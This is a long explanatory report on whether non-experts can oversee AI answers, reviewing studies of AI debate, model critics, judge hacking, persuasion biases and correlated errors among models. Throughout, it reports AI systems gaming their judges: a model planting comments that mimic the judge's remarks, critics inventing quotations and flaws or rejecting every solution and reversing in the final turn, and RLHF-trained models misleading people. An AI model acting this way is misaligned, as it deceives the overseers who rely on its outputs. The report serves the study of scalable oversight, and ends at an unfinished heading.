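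The study's design partly caused the low starting accuracy. Carro and colleagues wanted about half their judges to hold a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft do not exist, so they randomly dropped some responses from the larger group when the split was uneven. They also wrote each false statement to fit the false belief. People who began with that belief chose the right statement 20% of the time before the debate and 44% afterwards. Those with the true belief went from 62% to 70%. The overall rise of 16 points is good evidence that debate can correct a mistaken belief, but not of how much it would help an official who does not hold one.

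The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. The consultancy group included more people with true general beliefs, which helps explain why it started ten points higher and had less room to improve. After the sessions, the debate group was about nine points ahead, but chance could easily produce that gap in groups this small. Even after a debate, people's accuracy was not clearly better than chance.

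### Letting three people vote

The best result for human judges came from combining their answers. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three, 72 in all, and calculated from their individual answers how each group would have voted. With a simple majority, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, they were right 45.8% of the time before and 65.3% afterwards.

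Most of that rise came from the debate. Individual judges in much the same pool were right about 61% of the time after reading a debate, so weighted voting added only around four points. Largely independent errors would produce about that gain, since a majority of three independent judges who are each right 61% of the time would be right 66% of the time (0.61³ + 3 × 0.61² × 0.39).

Voting did not reliably correct a mistake that most of a group shared. Under weighted voting, groups were right after the debate 86% of the time if most members began with the true general belief, and 44% of the time if not. Three officials from the same office with the same training may therefore add less than three people with different backgrounds.

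In another experiment, people discussed the question in small groups after reading the debate. Their accuracy hardly changed, falling from 63.0% to 62.2%.

### Why the model judges gained little

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to models. With no instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

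The stronger models had little to learn, because the facts were probably in their training data. But the judges in Khan and colleagues' trial had not read the stories, so the debaters gave them new information.

In other runs, Carro and colleagues told the models to hold a false general belief, to make them more like the mistaken human judges. Results were again mixed. They told each model to judge from an assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been unpersuaded, or it may have been following the instruction to judge from that point of view. These runs are therefore poor evidence about how people with real beliefs would behave.

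### A critic that is free to agree

In all the debates described so far, somebody had to argue for the wrong answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a format closer to what the official would want. One model solves a problem and defends its solution, a critic is free to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison without a critic, the first model still defends its own solution, so no model has to argue for an answer it considers false.

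The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples. Elasky and colleagues scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge who accepts everything scores badly. They also examined how often judges who ruled correctly had worked through the problem themselves.

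| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Correct verdicts the judge had checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7 to 14 points | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14 points | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 16 points | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | None clear | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | None | 53% |

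The critic helped in three of the five pairings, where judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as they did without it. On code, where the researchers tested this, a second independent advocate did not help as much as the critic, so the judges needed someone who might object rather than just a second advocate.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a useful critic:

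- The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.
- The judge must test the critic's objections.

In every pairing, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this was not enough to meet the first condition. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was no better at checking than the judge working alone.

The two judges in those pairings also became less careful when a critic was added. Without one, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. That fell to 16–31% with a critic, when it otherwise tended to summarise what each side had said. A person could easily do the same. If the critic claims that a program fails on an input, the official should have someone run the program on that input before counting the objection for or against it.

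Five pairings are too few to prove that these conditions determine whether a pairing succeeds. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the trial cannot show how much each one matters. The successful pairings also used more capable models.

### What happens when models train on debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate as a training method, its original purpose. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. This kind of training is prone to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problem.

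When the model simply submitted solutions, it soon learned to include comments made to look like the judge's own remarks. 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten of its solutions contained comments like these. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and the critic earned whatever reward the solver lost. The judge's verdicts then stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers used the true answers as the reward. The critic added only about two points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak. A developer without correct answers to test against would not know when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy doesn't fall away is safer.

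The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded anything. It found real gaps in arguments but also raised trivial objections to the wording of problems. In early runs without a word limit, it won nearly every exchange by writing at great length. Debaters can also exploit the biases of human judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested this on 369 people.

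An official should therefore ask how the developer trained a critic before giving its objections much weight. If a critic objects to almost every answer, the fact that it objected is little evidence that an answer is wrong, however good its individual arguments are.

### Whether to let the first model reply

After the critic objects, the official could rule at once or let the first model reply. The trial results seem to conflict on which is better.

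In Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as those who saw the full exchange in 94–99% of cases, so one critique gave almost all of the benefit. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study also found that three rounds were no better than one.

In the 2026 training experiment, a reply made no difference with the ordinary judge. It did help when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to under 50 words. The model trained with a reply under the weakened judge became almost as accurate as one trained with a single critique under the ordinary judge.

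Weaker judges' need for more help cannot fully explain this finding. Elasky and colleagues' two unsuccessful pairings included the weakest judges in their trial, and extra rounds did not help them either.

The kind of mistake the critic makes may matter more. With the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues' critic often made unfounded claims, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution, and a reply let the first model expose them. Elasky and colleagues had not trained their critics to win, and these critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions. A reply is unlikely to correct that mistake, because it comes from the model that wrote the wrong solution. The two trials also measured different effects, and a reply can change what models learn over a long training run even if it seldom changes a single verdict.

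The official can sensibly start with one critique. If it contains an objection she can check herself, she does not need a reply. If the critic claims that page 12 assumes 80 invigilators and she cannot tell whether it does, she should ask the first model to point to the relevant line.

### Written critiques and invented flaws

A model's critiques can also help people find flaws without a debate or a verdict from the model. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries of short texts. People found about 50% more flaws when they had critiques from a model. They were also 50% more likely to find the intended flaw when somebody had written the summary to mislead them.

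The models could also sometimes detect that an answer was flawed without being able to describe the flaw. This gap did not clearly shrink as models got larger. A model's failure to produce a criticism is therefore only weak evidence that a claim is true.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. Contractors hid bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors then reviewed it, typically for about 50 minutes. Both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers tended to write fewer comments than the models and sometimes did not know the software library the code used.

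CriticGPT, for example, made a useful objection to a function that was supposed to open only files inside one folder. The function checked only that the file's path began with the folder's name, and CriticGPT pointed out that another folder's name could begin the same way. Few laypeople would notice this, but anyone with a technician's help could confirm it by creating such a folder and trying to open a file in it.

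Model critics also report flaws that don't exist. Contractors rated CriticGPT's critiques for invented bugs and trivial complaints, and longer critiques tended to contain more of both. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques before submitting them often deleted some of the comments. The edited critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's alone and included fewer invented ones.

*PRISM* (2026) evaluated AI systems that review scientific papers. The share of reported flaws that were invented ranged from about 3.6% for Reviewer2 to 16.2% for CycleReviewer, and all the invented flaws were minor. Reviewer2 found 64% of the papers' critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviewers.

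A low rate of invented flaws in ordinary reviews may not carry over to a critic rewarded in training for winning, as the invented quotations in the 2026 training experiment show. Invented flaws can also look convincing. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) gave models the text of papers without the figures, and some still wrote confident, specific criticisms of the figures. The official can guard against this with little effort by asking the critic to name the page and line it objects to, and ignoring any objection that points to something the document does not contain.

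### Facing a model that is usually right

Few of these trials closely resemble the official's situation, in which a person judges an answer that the model chose itself and that is probably right.

| Trial | Judges | How often the first model argued for the truth | Could the second model agree with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Half the time | No |
| Khan and colleagues | People and models | Half the time | No |
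| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Models | Half the time, or as often as it chose correctly | No |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Half the time | No |
| Carro and colleagues | People and models | Half the time | No |
| Elasky and colleagues | Models | About 60–74% of the time | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Models | Up to about 75% of the time | Yes, but training discouraged it |

Researchers had good reasons for making consultants argue for falsehoods half the time. Michael and colleagues describe this as a worst case, representing a model that has learned to sound right whether or not it is. Judges also can't rely on deferring to such a consultant, since a judge who always agrees scores 50%. These trials are relevant to the official if she seriously doubts a model's honesty.

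If a model has a good record, a judge should compare debate with simply accepting the model's answers, and the results then look much less impressive. In Khan and colleagues' trial, a model that could read the whole story answered 92.5% of a similar set of questions correctly. People who accepted its answers would have done about as well as the human judges of debates, who scored 88%. In Carro and colleagues' trial, the five commercial models were right 85–93% of the time before any debate, while people who read a debate were right 57.6% of the time.

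Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the official's errors with a model that is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. Judges ended up agreeing with the consultant 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. After debates, they chose the right answer 70% of the time. If those rates held, the official's errors would be as follows.

| Procedure | False acceptances | False rejections |
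|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 50 | 0 |
| Hear the model alone | 31 | 153 |
| Hear a debate | 15 | 285 |

Compared with always accepting, debate would prevent 35 false acceptances but cause 285 false rejections. It would be worth using only if a false acceptance did at least about eight times as much harm as a false rejection. That might be true for a decision about hospital staffing, but it is unlikely for one about renting exam halls.

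The estimate probably underestimates debate, because a judge who knew that the model was usually right would give its answer more weight. But knowing this can also lead judges to rely too much on the model, as may have happened in the experiment where people spent 20 minutes researching GPT-4's answers.

A critic that is free to agree suits a usually correct model better than an opponent that must always object, because the critic can let most true claims stand. Elasky and colleagues' results support this, though their judges were all models and their problems had definite answers. Even with such a critic, the official would need to watch false rejections closely. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, lowering the false acceptance rate by ten percentage points prevents five errors, but raising the false rejection rate by just over half a point adds five.

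## Guarding the judge against persuasion and bias

Suppose the staffing plan is wrong, and the official would spot the error in 80% of the arguments a model could write for it. She would accept a randomly chosen argument 20% of the time. If the model writes ten independent arguments and can tell which ones she would accept, it can find at least one 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Training that rewards acceptance selects arguments in the same way, but from far more than ten drafts, and this can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this pressure concentrates a model's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

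A justification that survives such selection may have been accepted for reasons unrelated to its truth. The number of such reasons depends on what the judge can test. Tone and length don't affect whether Lean's kernel accepts a proof, but a person who can't check a step has to go by something else, such as how confident, thorough or technical it sounds.

### Four ways to tilt a debate

Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University measured the effect of such features in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had two models debate each of four short detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had believed guilty. Each side spoke three times and could interpret the story's facts but not invent any.

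The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to include one of four manipulations, leaving the other side's unchanged. They did this for each side in turn, which produced 64 manipulated debates alongside four unaltered ones. Each of 369 people read one debate, with no other information about the case, and picked the suspect they thought was guilty.

| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift towards that side |
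|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to the facts from its opening statement | 9.2 points |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points |
| Jargon | Used legal or technical terms that added nothing | 7.2 points |
| Verbosity | Used more words and supporting detail than it needed | 11.1 points |

Together, the four manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2. Only 72 to 76 people saw each manipulation, and none of the four shifts was statistically significant alone. The true and false sides used the manipulations equally often, so the shift came from the manipulations rather than from which side was right. About half the judges ruled correctly, whether or not the debate included a manipulation.

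The 8.6-point figure is for manipulations that Liu and colleagues had selected because they worked on models. Six models judged every debate beforehand, and a manipulated version was kept only if it swung at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it. Ordinary padding or jargon might therefore have less effect, although training a model on verdicts would select for effective manipulations in a similar way.

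The average also makes the comparison with plain debates look clearer than it is. The side that spoke first won 71% of votes in plain debates, 67% when it used a manipulation and 50% when its opponent used one. On these figures, manipulation helped only the side that spoke second, but just 72 people read plain debates, too few to tell whether the difference between the sides is real.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, but the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories, so those stories may have been easier. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% by story.

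### What protected the judges and what did not

Of the 242 people whose explanations the researchers analysed, 56 relied mainly on physical evidence. They were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. In one story, about a stolen necklace, the thief's high heels had left marks in a carpet. People who relied on physical evidence in that story were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the others, many of whom wrongly suspected a colonel because he had large pockets.

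Part of the overall gap comes from differences between the stories, since people rarely cited physical evidence in the two hardest ones. In a story about a missing footballer, those who cited it did slightly worse than the rest. A debater can also describe a real clue misleadingly, and citing physical evidence did not protect people from manipulation. In manipulated debates, those who cited it chose the manipulated side 69% of the time, compared with 62% for everyone who explained their verdict.

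Most people could not tell when a debater was using one of these techniques. In manipulated debates, 55% reported biased behaviour, compared with 49% in plain ones. The 30% who identified the manipulated side had voted for it less often than the others (48% against 63%), but they were asked after giving their verdict and may have been readier to find fault with a side they had already rejected. Their verdicts were no more accurate than anyone else's, and people who knew the technique by name voted for the side using it just as often as those who didn't.

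### Training on approval

Liu and colleagues told their models which techniques to use, but models can also learn to persuade without instructions when their training rewards approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that this training made people more likely to accept wrong answers. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have thought the model had improved.

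More recent experiments have used models as judges, because training needs thousands of verdicts. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026), a small model trained on the verdicts of another small model. Between steps 101 and 150 of one run, the judge accepted over 99.9% of the wrong answers that were complete and 97% of those that a length limit had cut off. The researchers saw ordinary faults in the answers, such as arithmetic slips, but no odd strings of characters that might have confused the judge. A person would notice an unfinished answer, so these rates do not apply to the official.

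This can happen without a separate judge. Zhou (2026) reports in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that training a model on its own verdicts makes it more convincing but not more correct.

### Why errors that lean one way are worse

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) use the term "judge hacking" for exploiting a judge's weaknesses. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, they argue that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. In UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, explains how systematic errors differ from random ones.

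If the official gets one small question in ten wrong at random, a majority vote removes most of the errors, as it does for the steps of a long argument. Debaters also cannot plan around these errors, because nobody can predict which questions the official will get wrong.

Suppose she and all her colleagues forget that invigilators need a break between sessions, and this affects one question in a hundred. Each of them is right 99% of the time, but on the affected questions they all give the same wrong answer, however often anyone asks. A debate narrows to one question, and the debaters influence which one, so a dishonest model can build its argument to make the debate end on a question about breaks. To avoid the error, a review would have to reach its conclusion through questions that people answer correctly.

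Irving's proposed repair assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. The honest side should then win only with an argument that could survive that many errors anywhere. To enforce this, the opponent gets the right to overrule the human judge on a limited share of questions:

1. A program saves a copy of the opponent before the debate.
2. It asks the copy about a random sample of questions, restoring it each time, to confirm that it would overrule the human answer on no more than a share ε of them.
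3. The debate begins. If it reaches a question that the copy would overrule, the opponent can set the answer itself.

With perfect players, the first model wins exactly when it has an argument that is robust to an ε share of errors. If ε is 1%, a true claim that depends on a single human judgment will lose, because the opponent can overrule that judgment. A claim with many independent lines of support can still win. The repair prevents some false acceptances, but it also rejects true claims whose only arguments are fragile, much as the stability condition does in prover–estimator debate.

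A reader of the post pointed out that this could be severe, because if only a tiny fraction of all possible questions bears on a claim, the opponent can overrule every relevant question.

The "1% of questions" also depends on which questions are counted. People may be right on 99% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer almost every debate into the other 1%. Developers can observe which questions their debaters end on, but UK AISI's post acknowledges that the error rate on those questions would still be an assumption. Larger teams with more expertise and time could check some of the answers. Otherwise, Irving suggests raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks and then lowering it a little. This bases ε on how high it can go while the system still makes progress, rather than on how often people err.

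### What critics learned to exploit

In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) saw judge hacking develop as they trained two copies of a Qwen model on competition mathematics. One copy proposed a solution, the other criticised it, and a weaker Llama model decided whether the solution was correct. In the longer version of the debate, the proposer could reply and the critic had the last word.

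The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, repeating that it was incomplete or "not sufficient as a proof". In the longer version, it also learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. After about 50 training steps, the weak judge began to reject far more correct solutions. A stronger judge also began to reject more of them, but the change was slower and smaller.

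The proposer's solutions nevertheless kept getting more accurate. With the weak judge, its final accuracy was between those of a model trained without a critic and a model trained on the true answers. The researchers ran each version only once, and they had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the version without a critic.

A developer who only wants better solutions might accept this outcome, because users would never see the critic. But the official could not accept it, because she relies on the critic's objections to decide a case.

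Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which rewarded the critic only for rejections and let it speak last. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is baseless, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They have not established whether such changes would work or just lead the critic to use subtler tricks.

*Debate with self play best of n optimization* seems to suggest the opposite, since extra rounds of debate reduced overfitting to the judge. But its method picks the best of many arguments that the models already tend to write, whereas training can gradually produce arguments that the original model would almost never have written, such as a planned reversal in the last turn. A review that holds up against the best of a few hundred drafts may therefore still fail against a model trained against the same judge.

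### Committing to an opinion first

The official can write down her own estimate before she sees the model's answer. Participants in *Confirmation Bias* did so for every question, but their confidence in wrong answers grew after they researched them. Since no one skipped this step, the experiment cannot show whether it helped. On a case she could not have solved, her estimate will often be close to 50%, which gives her little basis for resisting a fluent argument. But she can use her estimate afterwards to see how far the model has moved her, and ask which checked fact justified the change. The step takes a minute, though people sometimes defend a first guess because they have written it down.

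Stronger versions force people to think before they can use the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, called this cognitive forcing. One of their designs made people decide before seeing an AI's recommendation, and another made them wait for it. Cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong recommendations compared with simply showing explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An exam board that adopts such a step should expect staff to look for ways around it.

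Having to consider the opposite answer may help a little. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues showed half of them a model's arguments for both answers to each question. Those people were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than it would have by always accepting the model's answer.

Liu and colleagues made participants spend a minimum time on every turn of the debate, but the manipulations still affected verdicts, so slower reading is not enough by itself. They suggest giving judges a checklist that covers the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments, and cite courtroom research in which such measures made judges' rulings vary less. Less variation means fewer random errors, but if the checklist omits breaks between sessions, every official using it would overlook them.

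### Limiting length and matching formats

Word limits are easy to enforce, and verbosity had the largest estimated effect of the four manipulations. Carro and colleagues limited debaters to 100 words per turn to keep people's attention, but did not compare this with longer turns. The evidence for limits comes mainly from models. In the debate-training experiment, for example, the critic won by writing at great length. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added meaningless padding to answers and found that the padding's effect on verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.55 with a small judge to about 0.13 with stronger ones, though none was free of the bias.

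A limit can also cut out evidence the judge needs. A false claim such as "there are enough invigilators" takes four words, but showing that it is false for one Friday may take a table. The official should limit each side's commentary but leave room for quotations, records and calculations she can check.

The judge can also require both sides to use the same format: the claim, the page it concerns, the evidence and what follows from it. This makes padding and jargon easier to spot, but a fallacy can still fit the format. If a third model rewrites both cases in plain language, it may introduce errors, so each side should confirm that the new version still makes that side's argument.

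Speaking order needs separate treatment because researchers disagree about which position helps. Liu and colleagues report an advantage for the first speaker, whereas Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which model judges favoured the second. In their own trial, debaters wrote each round simultaneously, and the researchers prepared every debate in both orders. An official could read a debate in one order while a colleague reads it in the other, though this doubles the total reading time. If they reach different verdicts, order may have affected the result, and neither verdict should carry much weight.

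### Hiding which answer the model favours

Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal debate judge as someone who has no prior leaning and doesn't know which side the untrusted model favours, but they did not test this arrangement. Hiding the model's answer should remove the judge's temptation to look only for support for it. It also withholds useful evidence, since a model that is usually right is probably right this time.

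The official can get most of both benefits by reading two unlabelled cases, writing down her verdict, and only then looking at the model's answer. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time, her blind verdicts are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. When her verdict matches the model's answer, that answer is right about 98% of the time. When it doesn't, the model is still right about 89% of the time (0.95 × 0.3 against 0.05 × 0.7). Her disagreement is therefore a good reason to look for another check, but not enough on its own to overrule the model.

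Blinding is often impractical. The district has asked for twelve days and the model's answer is that ten are enough, so everyone at the board knows which answer came from the model. Someone else would have to prepare the two cases and keep the judge from learning which one supports the model's answer.

### Juries

Voudouris and colleagues propose diverse juries as a defence against judge hacking. The classical argument for juries is that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows, provided the judges are independent and each is right more than half the time. Nine judges who are each right 60% of the time reach the right verdict 73% of the time. But if an argument exploits a weakness that most of them share, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 27% of the time, and adding more judges of the same kind would lower that figure further.

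A diverse jury can help because people with different backgrounds tend to have different blind spots. An argument that ignores breaks might convince two planners but not someone who has worked as an invigilator. If no single trick fools more than a minority of the jury, a majority vote overrules mistakes that a single judge would make systematically. But when Carro and colleagues built panels from copies of a single model and gave most of the copies the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error.

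Models on a jury tend to make the same errors, so extra votes add less information than independent ones would. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found correlations of 0.66–0.71 between the errors of repeated votes from MiniMax models and 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models. At a correlation of 0.7, nine votes carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.7)). Mixing models from different companies did not make their errors independent when they all received the same prompt.

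Discussion can make a panel's views less diverse. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned personalities, the figures were 19% and 26%, although with only three judges the reversal could be due to chance. The official should collect written verdicts before the judges talk to each other.

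The debaters in that trial defended assigned statements and were not searching for the panel's weak points. A model that knew who the jurors were could exploit whatever most of them tend to overlook. The official can make this harder by drawing the jurors from a larger pool after the model has submitted its case, for the same reason that she draws the random column in Freivalds' test only after the model has committed to an answer. Three jurors would each have to give up an afternoon, so a board would probably reserve them for cases where accepting a false claim would do far more damage than it would in a decision about renting a hall.

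## Ruling when no available check is decisive

The stronger model's answer is still that a second exam on the same day does not lower marks. The official also asked a rival model from another company, which answered that it lowers a candidate's score by about three marks out of 100. Both cite real studies. The rival's are studies of school pupils, and according to the stronger model they did not account for which pupils choose heavy timetables. The rival's reply is that correcting for this hides the effect. The official can't test either answer before June, and she doesn't know enough statistics to check the reasoning behind them.

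### A novice and two experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice in this position can have good reason to trust one expert over another without becoming an expert. Much of what experts say is esoteric, meaning outsiders cannot tell whether it is true, but some statements are exoteric, meaning outsiders can check them. The official can confirm how many students a study covered, but not whether its statistical correction was appropriate.

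Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a novice's belief. In direct justification, she has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. In indirect justification, she judges the experts by how they argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more and so is more likely to be right. The novice then has reason to believe that this expert has good reasons, without having those reasons herself.

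He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments the experts exchange
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

### Brewer's objection

Courts have long struggled with the same problem. A jury needs experts only because it lacks their experience. *An Epistemologist in the Bramble-Bush* quotes the American judge Learned Hand, who complained in 1901 that a jury must choose between two expert statements "each founded upon an experience foreign in kind to their own".

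Scott Brewer, a legal scholar, argued in 1998 that a non-expert court has no rational way to choose between opposing experts. *Expertise on Trial* (2018) sets out Brewer's reasons. Judges lack the knowledge to second-guess the science. They can look for contradictions, but few errors are obvious enough for a layperson to notice. A confident manner has no particular connection with the truth. Credentials help only if the court knows whose credentials to trust, and opposing experts often have equally good ones. Brewer concludes that when sincere experts are about equally qualified, a non-expert choosing between them does no better on average than by tossing a coin.

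Brewer would reject such a verdict even if it happened to be correct, just as people would reject a ruling that a traffic light was red if the court had decided by coin toss. Brewer proposes giving these cases to judges who also have scientific training. *Expertise on Trial* replies that nobody can expect every judge to be an expert in the fields that come before the court.

Goldman's list suggests another reply, because track records and interests can distinguish between two experts with equal credentials. But Goldman concedes that a juror cannot collect a witness's track record. Brewer's conclusion therefore seems right for a court that has only the experts' performances and qualifications, but too strong for someone who can find out more. The official, for example, can test both models on 200 old questions with known answers in an afternoon.

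### Arguments, interests and appraisals

Indirect justification is weak evidence when the experts are AI models. Goldman warns that skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are, and cites Brewer's point that manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it. Training on human approval similarly rewards a convincing manner. Unanswered objections are slightly better evidence, but models seldom fail to reply. The official can still count exoteric mistakes. If one model misreports the size of a study, she has some reason to trust it less on the statistics.

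Interests measurably affect human experts' judgments. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Saks (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers paid 108 experts to review the same case files. The researchers told some experts they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence, and the experts' risk scores tended to favour the side they thought had hired them.

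*Trials & tribulations* recounts the US Supreme Court's 1858 observation that parties could obtain as many opposing expert opinions as they wanted. AI models make such opinions almost free, since anyone can ask a leading question. The official should therefore find out who asked the model and in what words. She can also ask it herself, first as a district that wants twelve days and then as a treasurer who wants to save money. An answer that changes with the person asking is poor evidence about exams, but one that stays the same rules out only one kind of bias.

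For appraisals, the official can look at benchmark scores and reports from outside testers. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that a trustworthy source must also communicate where its reliability is limited, so a useful appraisal would report how often the model was wrong when it sounded certain. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) treats authority as relative to the person consulting the model, but expertise as requiring an absolute level of knowledge. So both models may know far more than the official about exam research and still not know enough to settle this dispute.

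### What another model's agreement adds

Suppose the official asks a third model and it sides with the stronger one. Goldman shows that agreement can be worthless with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru. In terms of odds, when a second source agrees with the first:

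new odds = old odds × P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong)

A second source's agreement raises the odds that the first is right only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when it is wrong. A blind follower agrees with probability 1 in both cases, so its agreement does not change the odds.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far AI models meet this condition. They had models choose the better of two answers to each question and compared the choices with trusted labels. On a general test set, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 92% of the time on average. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56 (0 would mean no linear relationship, and 1 that they always failed together). On comparisons about safety, their accuracy was 71% and the correlation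 was 0.60.

These averages allow a rough calculation of what agreement between two such models is worth, if both are equally accurate.

| Test set | One model is right | Two agree, if errors were independent | Two agree, at the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 92% | 99% | 95% |
| Safety | 71% | 86% | 75% |

On the general set, the second model would agree about 96% of the time when the first was right, but also about 60% of the time when it was wrong. Disagreement is much more informative. The models would disagree on only about 6% of these questions, but when they did, each would be right half the time, so confidence in the first would fall from 92% to 50%. The official should treat a second model's agreement as mild reassurance and its disagreement as a reason to stop.

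Larger panels have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The answers counted as correct were the majority votes of 100 people, often on ambiguous sentences, so some of the shared errors may have been defensible readings.

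The exam dispute is closer to a forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose outcomes were known, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1–0.3. Part of the models' correlation comes from how error is measured. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. But the models also shared a tendency to overestimate how often the events would happen.

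Choosing models from different companies does not prevent shared errors. In Hossain and colleagues' general test, errors correlated about as strongly between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's own models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a possible way to choose models that share fewer errors. They used a compression program to estimate how differently 38 models write. The tendency to give the same wrong answers, beyond chance, was about half as strong in the most different pairs of models as in the most similar. Nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way leads to better decisions.

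People can use a second model to flag suspect answers without asking it for an opinion. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how low a probability a second model assigned to the words of the first model's answer. Given one right and one wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, this measure ranked the wrong one as more suspect 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. The study used small, older models, and the method requires access to the second model's word probabilities, so the official would need a technician's help.

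### Whether a track record carries over

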